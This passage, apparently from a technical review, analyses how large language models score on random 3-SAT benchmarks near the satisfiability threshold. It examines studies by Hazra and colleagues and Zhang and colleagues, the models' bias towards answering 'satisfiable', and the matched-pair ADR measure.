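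There are also reasons to expect the opposite. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, because a model may notice a mistake and recover. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only a few steps in a long text are decisive, so most of the text adds little risk.

In SAT, the effect of a wrong step depends heavily on which step it is. Declaring a conflict too early doesn't change the label of an unsatisfiable formula, because that branch would have failed anyway, but on a satisfiable formula it can discard the only solution. A searcher that checked every witness before giving it, and whose only mistakes were closing branches too early, would label every unsatisfiable formula correctly however long the search. All its errors would be satisfiable formulas that it called unsatisfiable. A wrong step can also lead to the right label by luck. If every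 spoiled search ended in a coin flip, accuracy after 2,000 steps would be 0.57 instead of 0.14.

### Local search that gives up

The last answerer runs a local search such as WalkSAT and answers "unsatisfiable" if it has found no solution after a fixed number of flips. It is therefore right about every unsatisfiable formula. If it solves a satisfiable formula with probability r, its accuracy is 1 − p(1 − r). This is close to 1 at low α, where solutions are plentiful, and at high α, where few formulas are satisfiable. Accuracy dips in between if the flip limit is tight. For instance, if r = 0.7 at the crossover point, accuracy is 0.85.

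WalkSAT always uses its whole allowance of flips on unsatisfiable formulas, so its average effort over all formulas rises to the limit and stays there as α, the ratio of clauses to variables, increases. On satisfiable formulas alone, its effort peaks. In *Backbone Fragility and the Local Search Cost Peak*, Singer, Gent and Smaill (2011) ran WalkSAT on 5,000 satisfiable formulas at each of several ratios, with 1,000 runs per formula. The median number of flips was highest slightly above the crossover point and then declined. The decline is surprising because formulas keep losing solutions as α rises, which would make the exhaustive check take longer and longer.

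Singer and colleagues explain WalkSAT's difficulty near the threshold by the backbone, the set of literals that are true in every solution. Some satisfiable formulas there have a backbone that covers about 75 to 95 per cent of the variables. WalkSAT quickly reaches assignments that violate only a few clauses, but on the hard formulas these assignments are far from any solution. Singer and colleagues suggest that this happens when the backbone depends on a few clauses, because an assignment that violates those clauses can differ from the solutions in many variables. At higher ratios, many clauses fix each backbone literal, so assignments that violate only a few clauses tend to be closer to a solution.

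### A dip and a flat line

| Answerer | Accuracy as α rises | Effort as α rises |
|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | p(α), falling from 1 to 0 | Constant |
| Ratio-only rule | Larger of p and 1 − p, with a dip to 1/2 at the crossover point | Constant, apart from counting clauses |
| All assignments in random order | 1 throughout | Rises to 2^n and stays there |
| Backtracking with a step limit | Dips at the hardness peak if the limit is tight, otherwise 1 | Peaks near the crossover point, cut off at the limit |
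| Backtracking with error rate ε | About (1 − ε)^T, lowest where T is largest | Peaks near the crossover point |
| Local search that gives up | 1 − p(1 − r), with a dip if the limit is tight | Rises to the limit; peaks on satisfiable formulas alone |

The ratio-only rule produces a dip in accuracy near the crossover point, so a dip does not prove that a model searches. A model that does search can produce a flat curve. Accuracy stays flat for a backtracker that has more steps than it needs, and effort has no peak for an exhaustive checker. On very small formulas, even a good backtracker's effort barely peaks. If accuracy falls to nearly 0 at high α, as it does when a model always answers "satisfiable", the model can't be completing many correct refutations.

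Prompt length also affects the curves, because with n fixed, a higher α means more clauses to read. In the tests of Hazra and colleagues, a ten-variable formula grows from 10 clauses at α = 1 to 110 at α = 11. As α rises, a model that misreads long inputs will lose accuracy whether or not it searches, and a model that copies out every clause will write more.

Neither effect produces a peak, but a steady rise in token count can hide one. Suppose a model uses 10 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) to copy each clause and 50 for each branch point. With 75 variables, going from α = 4.3 to α = 6 adds about 1,275 tokens of copying but shortens the search by at most 750 tokens if the model branches as well as Tableau. The total would rise even though the search became shorter. Anyone who measures effort by token counts therefore has to compare formulas of equal length or correct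 for length statistically, as Verma does.

### Observations that separate the answerers

Requiring a witness removes most of the credit for guessing, although a correct answer of "unsatisfiable" may still be a guess. If a satisfiable formula counts as solved only when the model gives a valid assignment, always answering "satisfiable" scores 0 at every ratio. The ratio-only rule scores 0 below the crossover point and 1 − p above it, so its curve rises there instead of dipping. A witness is much better evidence of search near the crossover point than at low α. Coarfa and colleagues cite proofs that below an α of about 1.63, a very simple procedure usually finds a witness. It repeatedly picks a variable that occurs with only one sign, sets it accordingly and deletes the clauses this satisfies.

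Matched pairs test a model on both labels. Zhang and colleagues start from an unsatisfiable formula and make it satisfiable by flipping the sign of one literal, replacing one literal or, if neither works, deleting one clause. The clause-to-variable ratios of the two formulas then differ by at most 1/n, where n is the number of variables. Always answering "satisfiable" gets half the labels right but no complete pair. The same is true of a rule that uses only the ratio, unless deleting a clause moves the ratio across the rule's cutoff. A model that guesses "satisfiable" independently with probability q gets both formulas right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most one quarter.

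The two formulas in a pair differ in only one literal. That change barely moves the balance of signs or any similar average, so a rule based on such averages will usually give both formulas the same label. Equal ratios alone would not be enough, because the classifier of Xu and colleagues beat chance on formulas with the same n and the same m. Failing the pairs is weaker evidence than passing them, since a searcher with a tight limit or a high error rate also fails them.

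With n, α and the label held fixed, effort on individual formulas helps distinguish a backtracker from the ratio-only rule. The backtracker still takes longer on some formulas than on others, while the rule gives no reason to expect such variation. Accuracy is less reliable for this comparison. Xu and colleagues found that their classifier was right more often when it was confident, and that the formulas it was confident about also tended to be quick for a solver. Its accuracy would therefore fall as solver effort rose, even though it does not search.

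A lack of correlation with a solver's conflicts is also ambiguous, because formulas that are hard for WalkSAT or for an exhaustive check are not necessarily hard for MiniSat. Limits on output length add to the ambiguity because they cut off the longest attempts, and Verma leaves those responses out of the correlations.

Finally, one can rename the variables and shuffle the clauses. Verma proves that this changes neither whether a formula is satisfiable nor the length of its shortest resolution proof. On random 3-SAT it shouldn't change average accuracy either, because the renamed formula is as likely to be drawn as the original. The useful measure is how often a model changes its answer to the same formula. A completed, error-free search always gives the same answer. A backtracker that takes variables in alphabetical order follows a different path after renaming, so some of its answers will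 change if the step limit is tight. The ratio-only rule always gives the same answer because renaming leaves n and m unchanged.

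## Accuracy across the range of ratios in formulas of up to ten variables

The simplest way to use the hardness peak is to raise α in small steps and record how often a model answers correctly. Four researchers did this in two studies and reached different conclusions. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, tested GPT-4 Turbo and five weaker models and concluded that language models cannot reason. In 2025 they again found that most models fail near the threshold, but they thought DeepSeek R1 showed signs of having learned to reason. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning its developers trained it to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer.

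### Formulas and models

Both versions describe the same pool of 60,000 formulas, with 300 for each combination of n and α. Of these, 39,909 (about two thirds) are satisfiable. The researchers tested the models on random samples of about 6,000 formulas in 2024 and about 5,000 in 2025. They used both the menu puzzle and the plain list of clauses, and both the search and decision versions of the problem.

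The 2025 study covers OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Hazra and colleagues included R1 partly because its intermediate text is visible, so they could confirm that the model writes it token by token, without a search program behind it. They could not check this for other reasoning models of the time.

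An earlier preprint of the study, from April 2025, covered a slightly different set of models. In it, Hazra and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, outperformed the non-reasoning models, as R1 did. They also tested smaller models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on R1's output, and accuracy generally rose with size. The conference version omits these results and adds 90 per cent confidence intervals to the accuracy curves.

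### What the models scored

In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on the search problem fell to about 10 per cent near α = 4.267 and recovered at higher ratios. It did slightly better on the decision problem. The other five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, PaLM 2, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral) got worse as α rose and did not recover. GPT-4 Turbo was also the best of the six at recognising unsatisfiable formulas. Showing it three worked examples raised its accuracy at lower ratios but reduced it at high ones.

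In the 2025 study, all four non-reasoning models did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10 per cent around the threshold, in what Hazra and colleagues call the hard region. Worked examples did not help there. R1 also did worse in the hard region, but was still more accurate there than the other models were on easy formulas. The pattern was similar on the decision version. The four non-reasoning models had trouble recognising unsatisfiable formulas, while R1 usually recognised satisfiable ones but often could not produce a satisfying assignment.

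At high α, almost every formula is unsatisfiable, so the correct answer is almost always an empty one. A model strongly biased towards "satisfiable" keeps proposing assignments and scores close to 0, as the weaker 2024 models seem to have done. The accuracy of the 2025 models recovered at these ratios because they returned empty answers more often. The wording of the prompt may have contributed. The 2025 menu puzzle introduces the rule about empty answers with "Importantly" and includes an instruction to check carefully, and the 2024 puzzle has neither.

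Hazra and colleagues also plotted accuracy on satisfiable formulas against the share of all 2^n assignments that satisfy each formula. The non-reasoning models did better when this share was larger, both inside and outside the hard region. R1's accuracy hardly changed with this share.

The last tests used 2-SAT and Horn formulas, which a program can always solve quickly. On 2-SAT, the non-reasoning models' accuracy dipped near α = 1, the threshold for large formulas. On Horn formulas, in which each clause has at most one positive literal, their accuracy showed no clear pattern. R1 was close to perfect on both.

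### How Hazra and colleagues explain the dip

Hazra and colleagues use the computer scientist Léon Bottou's definition of reasoning as manipulating knowledge one already has to answer a new question. On their account, the easy regions contain statistical features that let a model answer without reasoning in this sense. For example, a long prompt usually means that the formula is unsatisfiable. Near the threshold such features are weak or absent, so a model has to combine many steps of choosing, propagating and backtracking, and most models can't. They interpret R1's better results there as a shift from matching patterns to structured search. They also found what looked like backtracking in its reasoning traces.

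R1 sometimes reaches wrong conclusions and often stops before it has explored every branch, even though the formulas have at most ten variables and 110 clauses. Classical solvers handle thousands of variables. The paper does not claim that R1 is a reliable solver.

In 2024, Hazra and colleagues thought larger models were unlikely to do much better in the hard region. R1 does much better there, but this is not a clear test of their prediction, because R1 is the same size as V3 and differs from it in training.

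Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown's classifier performed well above chance at the crossover point, so the claim that statistical features are nearly absent at the threshold is too strong. A language model could not easily compute all the features the classifier used, so it may still have few useful ones available. But the dip in accuracy does not by itself show that only reasoning could have helped.

### What a score of 10 per cent implies

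A score of 10 per cent on the search version is surprisingly low. At the crossover point half of the formulas are unsatisfiable, so a model that always returned an empty answer would score 50 per cent. A model that scores 10 per cent there gave the correct empty answer to at most one in five of the unsatisfiable formulas. For the others it must have returned an assignment that violates some clause, or no usable answer. At a lower ratio, where only a quarter of the formulas are unsatisfiable, a model with the same score could have answered at most two in five of them correctly.

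The non-reasoning models either did not check their assignments or checked them badly. Their mistakes do not look like those of a search that runs out of space, because a search that checks each assignment and returns an empty answer when it gives up would score at least the share of formulas that are unsatisfiable.

As α rises further, the same models start to return empty answers, and the length of the prompt could easily be the cause. In the 2024 tests, prompts had about 500 tokens at low ratios and about 1,200 at high ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo may treat a long prompt as a sign that the formula is unsatisfiable. They also found that models more often outlined a method without carrying it out when the formula was large.

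A model could produce the same easy–hard–easy curve just by returning one random assignment up to α = 6 and an empty answer above that. With ten variables, a random assignment satisfies all the clauses with probability (7/8)^(10α), so the model would score 26 per cent at α = 1, 7 per cent at α = 2 and 0.3 per cent at α = 4.3. At α = 7 the expected number of solutions is only 0.09, so at least 91 per cent of formulas are unsatisfiable and the empty answer is correct for them. The real models evidently did better than this at low ratios. A single pass through the clauses, setting variables to satisfy each in turn, would beat a random assignment when solutions are plentiful.

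The accuracy of the four non-reasoning models is therefore consistent with guessing quickly on short formulas and giving up on long ones. This agrees with the view of Hazra and colleagues that these models rely on shortcuts. But it also means that the dip in accuracy may be unrelated to which formulas are hardest for solvers.

### Eight sizes on one curve

Hazra and colleagues define the hard region as the range of ratios at which some formulas are satisfiable and others are not. The definition is based on these labels rather than on a solver's effort. In large formulas, the range with mixed labels is also where solvers need the most effort, but this does not hold for formulas as small as these. The pool contains unsatisfiable formulas from α = 2.6 upwards and satisfiable ones up to α = 11, so most of the sweep would count as hard by this definition.

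The crossover point also lies above 4.267 for every size in the pool. The estimates below interpolate between the exact value for three variables and Crawford and Auton's measurement for 20. The last column is (7/8)^(4n), an average over all formulas, including unsatisfiable ones.

| Variables (n) | Possible assignments | Formulas in the pool | Estimated crossover point (α) | Chance that a random assignment is a witness at α = 4 |
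|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3,000 | 6.5 | 20% |
| 4 | 16 | 7,500 | 5.9 | 12% |
| 5 | 32 | 9,000 | 5.6 | 7% |
| 6 | 64 | 4,500 | 5.4 | 4% |
| 7 | 128 | 3,000 | 5.2 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 256 | 13,500 | 5.1 | 1.4% |
| 9 | 512 | 3,000 | 5.0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 16,500 | 4.9 | 0.5% |

The average crossover point, weighted by the number of formulas, is about 5.3, and the crossover point for every size tested is above 4.267. If a model's accuracy is lowest at 4.267, a solver's effort is therefore a poor explanation, because it should not peak there on formulas this small. The ratio-only rule should not do worst there unless the model has learned the threshold for large formulas and applies it to small ones. The guess-then-give-up procedure could still explain the dip, because its accuracy is lowest just before the ratio at which the model starts to give up, whatever that ratio is.

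Formulas of different sizes also differ greatly in difficulty at the same ratio. At α = 4, a random assignment is about 40 times as likely to satisfy a three-variable formula as a ten-variable one. A separate accuracy curve for each n would therefore be useful, but both versions of the study plot all sizes together.

The mix of formula sizes changes along the curve. All eight sizes occur at whole-number ratios, but formulas with three, seven or nine variables occur only there. A ratio of 4.3 occurs only with ten variables, and 4.25 only with four and eight. Above α = 6 all the ratios are whole numbers, so each size makes up one eighth of the formulas. At the fractional ratios below 6, ten-variable formulas make up three eighths.

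The formulas on the right-hand side of the curve are therefore smaller on average than most of those in the middle, which could partly explain why accuracy recovers above α = 6. Hazra and colleagues smoothed their 2024 curves by averaging over four neighbouring ratios. This evens out jumps between points but can't correct for a difference in formula size between the middle and the right-hand side.

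Individual points are also based on few formulas. The pool has 200 combinations of n and α, so a sample of 5,000 gives about 25 formulas for each. An accuracy of 10 per cent on 25 formulas has a standard error of 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to show a large drop but not to locate its lowest point to within a few tenths of α.

Hazra and colleagues say that inherent hardness explains the decline better than size alone. Their pooled curves can't show whether this is right, because the number of variables and the number of clauses both vary. Plotting accuracy against α for the ten-variable formulas alone would be a better test, and the pool already contains 16,500 of them.

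Even then, the formulas may be too small for the test to work, since a good search needs very few steps to solve ten variables at any ratio. A model could also list the assignments and check each one. R1 can use up to 32,000 tokens for its reasoning, which gives it 500 tokens for each of the 64 assignments to six variables, more than enough to check them all. For ten variables it has only about 31 tokens for each of the 1,024 assignments. Rejecting a random assignment requires reading about eight clauses on average, so R1 couldn't write out the full list. But most sizes in the pool have few enough assignments to list, so we can't tell from high accuracy on them whether a model is backtracking or listing.

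### Accuracy and the number of solutions

Non-reasoning models do better on formulas with more solutions. Guessing would explain this, since a random assignment succeeds with a probability equal to the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Local search could also explain it, as could backtracking with a limit or a high error rate, because solutions are easier to reach when there are many of them.

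The share of assignments that are solutions also falls as clauses are added, averaging (7/8)^m over random formulas with m clauses, whatever the number of variables n. Formulas with a large share of solutions therefore tend to have short prompts, so a model that only had trouble with long inputs would show the same relationship.

Hazra and colleagues plot the hard and easy regions separately, which reduces the effect of α but not that of n. In the 2024 data, the largest share of assignments satisfying a formula in the hard region was about 0.4. Only the smallest formulas have shares close to that at these ratios. A three-variable formula with twelve clauses may have only five distinct ones, in which case three of its eight assignments satisfy it, a share of 0.375. The average share for a ten-variable formula at α = 4 is 0.005. The formulas at the right-hand end of the hard-region plot must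 therefore be almost all tiny, and those at the left-hand end mostly larger.

Comparing formulas with the same n and m would isolate the effect of solution count. The data include the exact counts needed for this, but about 25 tested formulas per combination of n and m is too small a sample.

R1's flat curve is harder to interpret. Hazra and colleagues compare it to the curve of a classical solver, whose accuracy does not depend on the number of solutions. But a solver's curve is flat because the solver never makes mistakes, and R1 does. If R1 makes occasional mistakes while searching, it should do better on formulas with many solutions, because it usually finds one sooner and has fewer chances to go wrong. The lack of this trend may mean that the searches are all short at this size, or that most of R1's errors have little to do with how long it searches. The flat curve is evidence against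 guessing, since a guesser would do much worse when solutions are rare.

### 2-SAT and Horn formulas

Hazra and colleagues interpret the dip in 2-SAT accuracy near α = 1 as a sign that models are sensitive to structural hardness even in this simpler problem, but a good 2-SAT algorithm has no hardness peak there. The number of solutions a formula has and how well its ratio predicts its label do change around the transition, and both would affect the accuracy of a model that guesses.

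The position of the dip is another difficulty. The 2-SAT formulas have ratios from 1 to 10, so there are none below the threshold of 1 for comparison. For small formulas, the crossover point should again be higher than the threshold. At α = 1, a ten-variable 2-SAT formula has 1,024 · (3/4)^10 solutions on average, or about 58. Low accuracy at exactly that ratio would be odd whether the model searches or guesses. A dip somewhat above 1 would be easier to explain.

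A hardness peak is not expected for Horn formulas either, because unit propagation alone decides whether they are satisfiable, with no choices to undo. Hazra and colleagues used clauses with one or three literals and fixed the number of single-literal clauses at about half the number of variables. With fewer of these, their small formulas were satisfiable at every ratio. They followed the method of earlier work that used formulas with 20,000 variables. Any transition is bound to be gradual with only three to ten variables, so the lack of a clear pattern is not surprising.

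Only 4,860 of the 29,600 formulas in the 2-SAT set and 5,036 of the 31,200 in the Horn set are satisfiable. A model that always gave an empty answer would therefore score about 84 per cent on either set. R1 scores higher than that, but a fairly high score from one of the other models would mean little unless we also knew how often that model found a witness.

### How strong the evidence for R1 is

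The 2-SAT results provide some of the best evidence that R1 searches. With ten variables, a random assignment satisfies a 2-SAT formula at α = 2 with probability (3/4)^20, or 0.32 per cent, about the same as for a 3-SAT formula at α = 4.3. Yet R1 is almost perfect on 2-SAT and makes more mistakes on 3-SAT. A search would explain the difference, because a solver that follows all the consequences of a choice without a conflict never has to undo that choice in 2-SAT, but may have to in 3-SAT. However, the 3-SAT formula is also longer, with 129 literals against 40, so R1 may have misread it more often.

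R1 may have outperformed V3 partly because it had more space to write. V3 could write only 8,000 tokens in total, while R1 had up to 32,000 for its reasoning alone. Since R1 started from V3, Hazra and colleagues suggest that R1's advantage comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens what led to successful ones. One could check whether the extra space also contributed by stopping R1 after 8,000 tokens.

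R1's weakness at finding witnesses is a reason for caution about its accuracy on the decision version. A backtracking search shows that a formula is satisfiable by finding a witness, an assignment that satisfies it. If R1 labels a formula "satisfiable" on the decision version but can't give a witness on the search version, it may have guessed the label, and that guess would often be correct when two thirds of the formulas are satisfiable. It may also have had a nearly correct assignment with one wrong value. Asking for a witness every time and counting the clauses it violates would help distinguish these two explanations.

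Taken together, the scores are hard to explain if R1 was guessing, but they do not show which method it used. Because the formulas are so small, the scores are also weak evidence about whether R1 has difficulty where a backtracking solver does.

### Benchmarks that do not sweep the ratio

Most other tests vary the size of a problem and do not set the ratio directly. *BeyondBench* uses Boolean formulas with three to eight variables and five to 20 clauses. With eight variables, α cannot exceed 2.5, about half the estimated crossover point for random 3-SAT of that size. Within these ranges, only formulas with three variables and 20 clauses would reach the crossover point. All the formulas are also satisfiable, so guessing the label is no harder near the crossover point than elsewhere.

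*BeyondBench* makes problems harder by increasing their size, but reduces the size if the expected answer would take up too much of a model's token limit. Scores on these formulas can show how a model's accuracy changes as the number of variables and clauses grows, but not whether it changes near the crossover point, because almost none of the formulas are near that point.

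## Yes-or-no answers on larger formulas, and matched pairs

Formulas of up to ten variables leave little room for search, so an obvious next step is to test larger ones. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on formulas of up to 140 variables, and scored only the label, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". They first swept α, decided that this could not measure reasoning, and switched to matched pairs.

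### Five ratios at 75 variables

The first experiment uses 75 variables and ratios of 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5, with 320 formulas at each ratio. At this size, MiniSat's effort already has a clear peak, and the clauses still fit in a prompt, although the longest lists have more than 400.

If we extend Lundow and Markström's measurements down to 75 variables, nearly all formulas should be satisfiable at α = 3.5, about 87 per cent at 4.0, about a quarter at 4.5 and almost none from 5.0 upwards. Always answering "satisfiable" would therefore be right at these rates, for an average accuracy of about 0.42 over the five ratios. The ratio-only rule would average about 0.93. Its accuracy would never fall below about 0.75, because the crossover point for 75 variables is near 4.30 and the test includes no ratio between 4.0 and 4.5. A model that relied entirely on the ratio would therefore show only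 a shallow dip in accuracy.

Most of the models behaved much like the first rule, calling nearly every formula satisfiable at every ratio, so their accuracy was close to 1 at α = 3.5 and close to 0 from 5.0 upwards. Zhang and colleagues name four exceptions: GPT-5, o1, DeepSeek-reasoner (DeepSeek's reasoning model) and, surprisingly, the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5 was the only model whose share of "satisfiable" answers fell steadily as α rose, though it fell later and more gradually than the true share. o1 tended to answer "unsatisfiable", which improved its accuracy at high ratios but made it less accurate than most other models at 3.5, where every formula was satisfiable.

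GPT-3.5 Turbo's place in this group shows a weakness in the measure, because a model can avoid the bias towards "satisfiable" by guessing more evenly. Its F1 score for "unsatisfiable", which combines the share of unsatisfiable formulas a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label, fluctuated around 0.5. Coin flips would score 0.67 where every formula is unsatisfiable and less where few are.

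Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models do not reproduce the phase transition. This is true of the models' labels, but reproducing the transition would not have shown that the models search, since the ratio-only rule also has an abrupt transition. The flat curves are more informative because they show that most models were not using the ratio, although using it would have raised their accuracy a great deal. GPT-5's gradual decline could come from a search that often fails or from a rough estimate of the formula's length.

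MiniSat's median branch count peaked near the threshold, while the counts the models reported for their own work stayed low or fluctuated without a pattern. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a pronounced increase, and its labels were poor. The tested ratios are too far apart to locate a peak, but a model that searched and counted correctly should still have reported more branches at a ratio of 4.5 than at 3.5. Such self-reports are weak evidence either way, and Zhang and colleagues left them out of their later analysis because they did not match the solver's counts.

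### The habit of answering "satisfiable"

Other tests have found the same bias. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama3-70B called 80 per cent of the harder unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. It was right about only 16 per cent of them, compared with 53 per cent of the satisfiable ones. The error occurred with all three prompts, and was least frequent with the plain one. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B called 88.3 per cent of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. *SATBench* (2025), a set of 2,100 story puzzles made from SAT formulas, lists "satisfiability bias" among the typical errors. Its strongest model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 65 per cent on the hard unsatisfiable puzzles, where guessing would give 50.

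*The Tell-Tale Trace* suggests that the cause may be the model trying to find and verify an assignment when the task calls for a proof by contradiction. This could easily go wrong on a large formula, because a little local search soon finds an assignment that violates only a few clauses. Suppose the assignment violates three of the 338 clauses in a formula with 75 variables at α = 4.5, and the model checks 50 clauses at random. It will miss all three violations about 62 per cent of the time and report that the formula is satisfiable. A model that checks carelessly would then have a strong bias towards "satisfiable" even without guessing.

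This explanation fits only models that produce an assignment. A model that answers immediately may have learned that satisfiable formulas are more common, and yes-or-no answers alone can't distinguish the two cases. Counting the clauses that the model's assignment violates could distinguish them. A random assignment violates about 42 of 338 clauses, so one that violates only two or three reflects real work on the formula.

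### Unsatisfiable formulas where few exist

The second experiment tests whether models recognise unsatisfiable formulas at ratios where most formulas are satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues drew formulas at six ratios from 3.5 to 4.0, discarded those the solver found satisfiable, and kept 70 for each of thirteen sizes from 5 to 140 variables. They used the same prompt as before.

Accuracy fell as n grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables upwards. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-reasoner did better than the general-purpose models, several of which, now including GPT-3.5 Turbo, failed almost completely on larger formulas. The researchers tested only o1 up to 140 variables and stopped testing most other models earlier, once the trend was clear.

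Such formulas become rare as n grows. At α = 4.0, roughly one in five formulas with ten variables is unsatisfiable, compared with about one in sixteen with 140. At α = 3.5, the share for 140 variables may be a few in a million, although an estimate so far from the crossover point is unreliable. If the generator drew all six ratios equally often, about three quarters of the surviving 140-variable formulas would have α = 4.0, compared with less than a quarter of the ten-variable ones. The article does not give the actual mix of ratios.

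This selection seems unlikely to have given away the answer. Discarding satisfiable formulas leaves a random sample of the unsatisfiable ones at each ratio, with no planted contradiction. Every ratio used is below the crossover point, so the ratio-only rule would get every formula wrong. The balance of signs could be a subtler cue. A formula is harder to satisfy when its variables occur about equally often with and without negation, so the remaining formulas probably have more balanced signs than usual. But this cue should be strongest at large n, where the selection discards the largest share of formulas, and the models did worst there.

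A more serious weakness is that every correct answer is "unsatisfiable". A model that always gave that answer would score 100 per cent, and o1 had already leaned towards it. This tendency may partly explain o1's lead on the largest formulas.

The sharp drop at 25 variables comes before the search has to be long. Near the crossover point, Crawford and Auton's solver, Tableau, needed an average of only 2.5 branch points at this size. But the number of possible assignments grows from 1,024 with ten variables to more than 33 million with 25. A model that tried out assignments would struggle at about this size, while one that backtracked as well as Tableau would not. A plain backtracker that chose variables poorly would fall somewhere in between. Reading errors could also contribute, since the longest formulas grow from 40 clauses at ten variables to 100 at 25.

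### One edit apart

For the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave each unsatisfiable formula a satisfiable partner by changing one literal or deleting one clause, and checked the result with MiniSat. They report that this worked for every formula. The test again uses 70 pairs for each size.

The edit can only succeed on a clause that is necessary for the contradiction. Call the unsatisfiable formula F and the edited clause C. If the partner has a witness, that witness satisfies every clause of F except C, since otherwise it would satisfy F. So F without C is satisfiable, and each of its solutions makes all three literals of C false. Flipping the sign of any one of these literals then makes C true, so flipping works wherever deleting the clause does. A script that tried enough clauses would therefore never need to delete one, and both formulas would have the same α.

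The pairs are thus hard for a model that checks clauses carelessly. With 25 variables at α = 4.0, the partner's witness satisfies 99 of the 100 clauses of the unsatisfiable formula. A model that finds this assignment but overlooks the one violated clause will call both formulas satisfiable. Far above the crossover point, however, a large formula usually contains many separate contradictions, so no single edit can make it satisfiable. These pairs therefore could not cover a full sweep up to a ratio of 10.

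The measure for these pairs is the accurate differentiation rate (ADR). For M pairs it is

ADR = (number of pairs with both labels correct) / M.

Let r_S be the share of satisfiable formulas that a model labels correctly, and r_U the share of unsatisfiable ones. Accuracy on the balanced set is then (r_S + r_U)/2. A pair counts only if both labels are correct, so ADR cannot exceed the smaller of r_S and r_U. At most (1 − r_S) + (1 − r_U) of the pairs can contain an error. This gives the bounds stated by Zhang and colleagues:

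max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_S, r_U) ≤ accuracy.

A model that recognises every satisfiable formula and 60 per cent of the unsatisfiable ones has an accuracy of 0.8 and an ADR of 0.6. Answerers that cannot tell the two formulas apart score as follows:

| Answerer | Accuracy | ADR | Pairs with both labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio-only rule | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
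| "Satisfiable" with probability 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

ADR's main advantage is that it is low for all of these. But a coin flip scores higher than a biased guess, although neither involves any reasoning, so when two models both score between 0 and 0.25, the difference between them may only be a difference in bias.

The last column suggests a correction, which is to subtract the share of pairs with both labels wrong from the share with both right. The difference is always r_S + r_U − 1, or twice the accuracy minus 1. A model with an accuracy of 0.5 therefore labels as many pairs exactly backwards as it labels correctly, whatever its ADR.

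ADR was close to 1 on the smallest formulas, at least for the better models. It can't have been for all of them, because recognition of unsatisfiable formulas already varied widely at five and ten variables. From 25 variables upwards, the general-purpose models were typically below 0.2 and the reasoning models scored higher. Zhang and colleagues interpret this order as a difference in reasoning, but they also report that from that size every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 0.5. The higher ADR of o1 and DeepSeek-reasoner at these sizes is therefore weak evidence that they could tell the formulas apart, because they may just have split their guesses more evenly between yes and no.

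GPT-5, by contrast, had an ADR of 0.79 with 25 variables, or about 55 of the 70 pairs. Its accuracy was therefore at least 0.79, and it labelled at most 21 per cent of the pairs backwards. This score is the best evidence in the study that a model worked through the clauses, because neither a bias nor the surface cues discussed earlier could plausibly produce it.

Zhang and colleagues were right to leave GPT-5's result at 50 variables out of their plot, because it rests on very little evidence. Its ADR there was 0.35, but only about 20 per cent of its runs finished before the time limit. If unfinished runs had counted as wrong, ADR could not have exceeded 0.20, so the figure must cover only finished runs. With 70 pairs, that leaves at most about 14 complete pairs, and only about three if time-outs affected the two formulas in a pair independently. Even with 14 pairs, the standard error is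 13 percentage points, so 0.35 is compatible with coin flips. The finished runs were probably not a random sample either.

For the first experiment, the article shows GPT-5 results on formulas with 75 variables but does not explain why it could answer those when most runs at 50 variables timed out. If many runs also failed at 75 variables, GPT-5's falling curve describes only the formulas it finished.

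### Easier clauses, other puzzles and witnesses

Zhang and colleagues repeated the paired test with 2-SAT, using 70 pairs at each of five sizes from 5 to 50 variables. GPT-5, which they tested only from ten variables up, kept a high ADR throughout. DeepSeek-reasoner's ADR dipped at 25 variables, and Claude Opus 4 failed almost completely above ten, mostly by calling unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. GPT-5 can evidently handle formulas with 50 variables, at least in 2-SAT. We would expect this contrast with 3-SAT from a model that searches, because 2-SAT needs no backtracking over earlier choices. However, unsatisfiable 2-SAT formulas can also be much shorter, because the threshold is at α = 1, so reading errors could also explain the contrast.

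They then translated the 3-SAT pairs into two other problems. The first, Vertex Cover, is to decide whether some set of at most k points in a network touches every connection. GPT-5's ADR with 25 variables dropped from 0.79 on the formulas to about 0.27 on the networks, close to what coin flips would give. The translation may be part of the reason. In the textbook version, a formula with 25 variables and 100 clauses becomes a network with 350 points and 625 connections, so the question is much longer. The second problem is a three-dimensional packing puzzle that has a solution exactly when the formula does. Reasoning models again had a lower ADR on it than on the formulas.

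Overall, the models gave the same answer to a formula and its network in 75.3 per cent of cases, and to a formula and its packing puzzle in 80.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models apply stable decision rules across representations. But a bias towards "yes" could alone produce similar figures, since someone who answers "yes" at random 89 per cent of the time gives matching answers in about 80 per cent of cases. The disagreements are more informative. The formula answer was correct in 73 per cent of the cases where it differed from the network answer, but in only 53 per cent of those where it differed from the packing answer.

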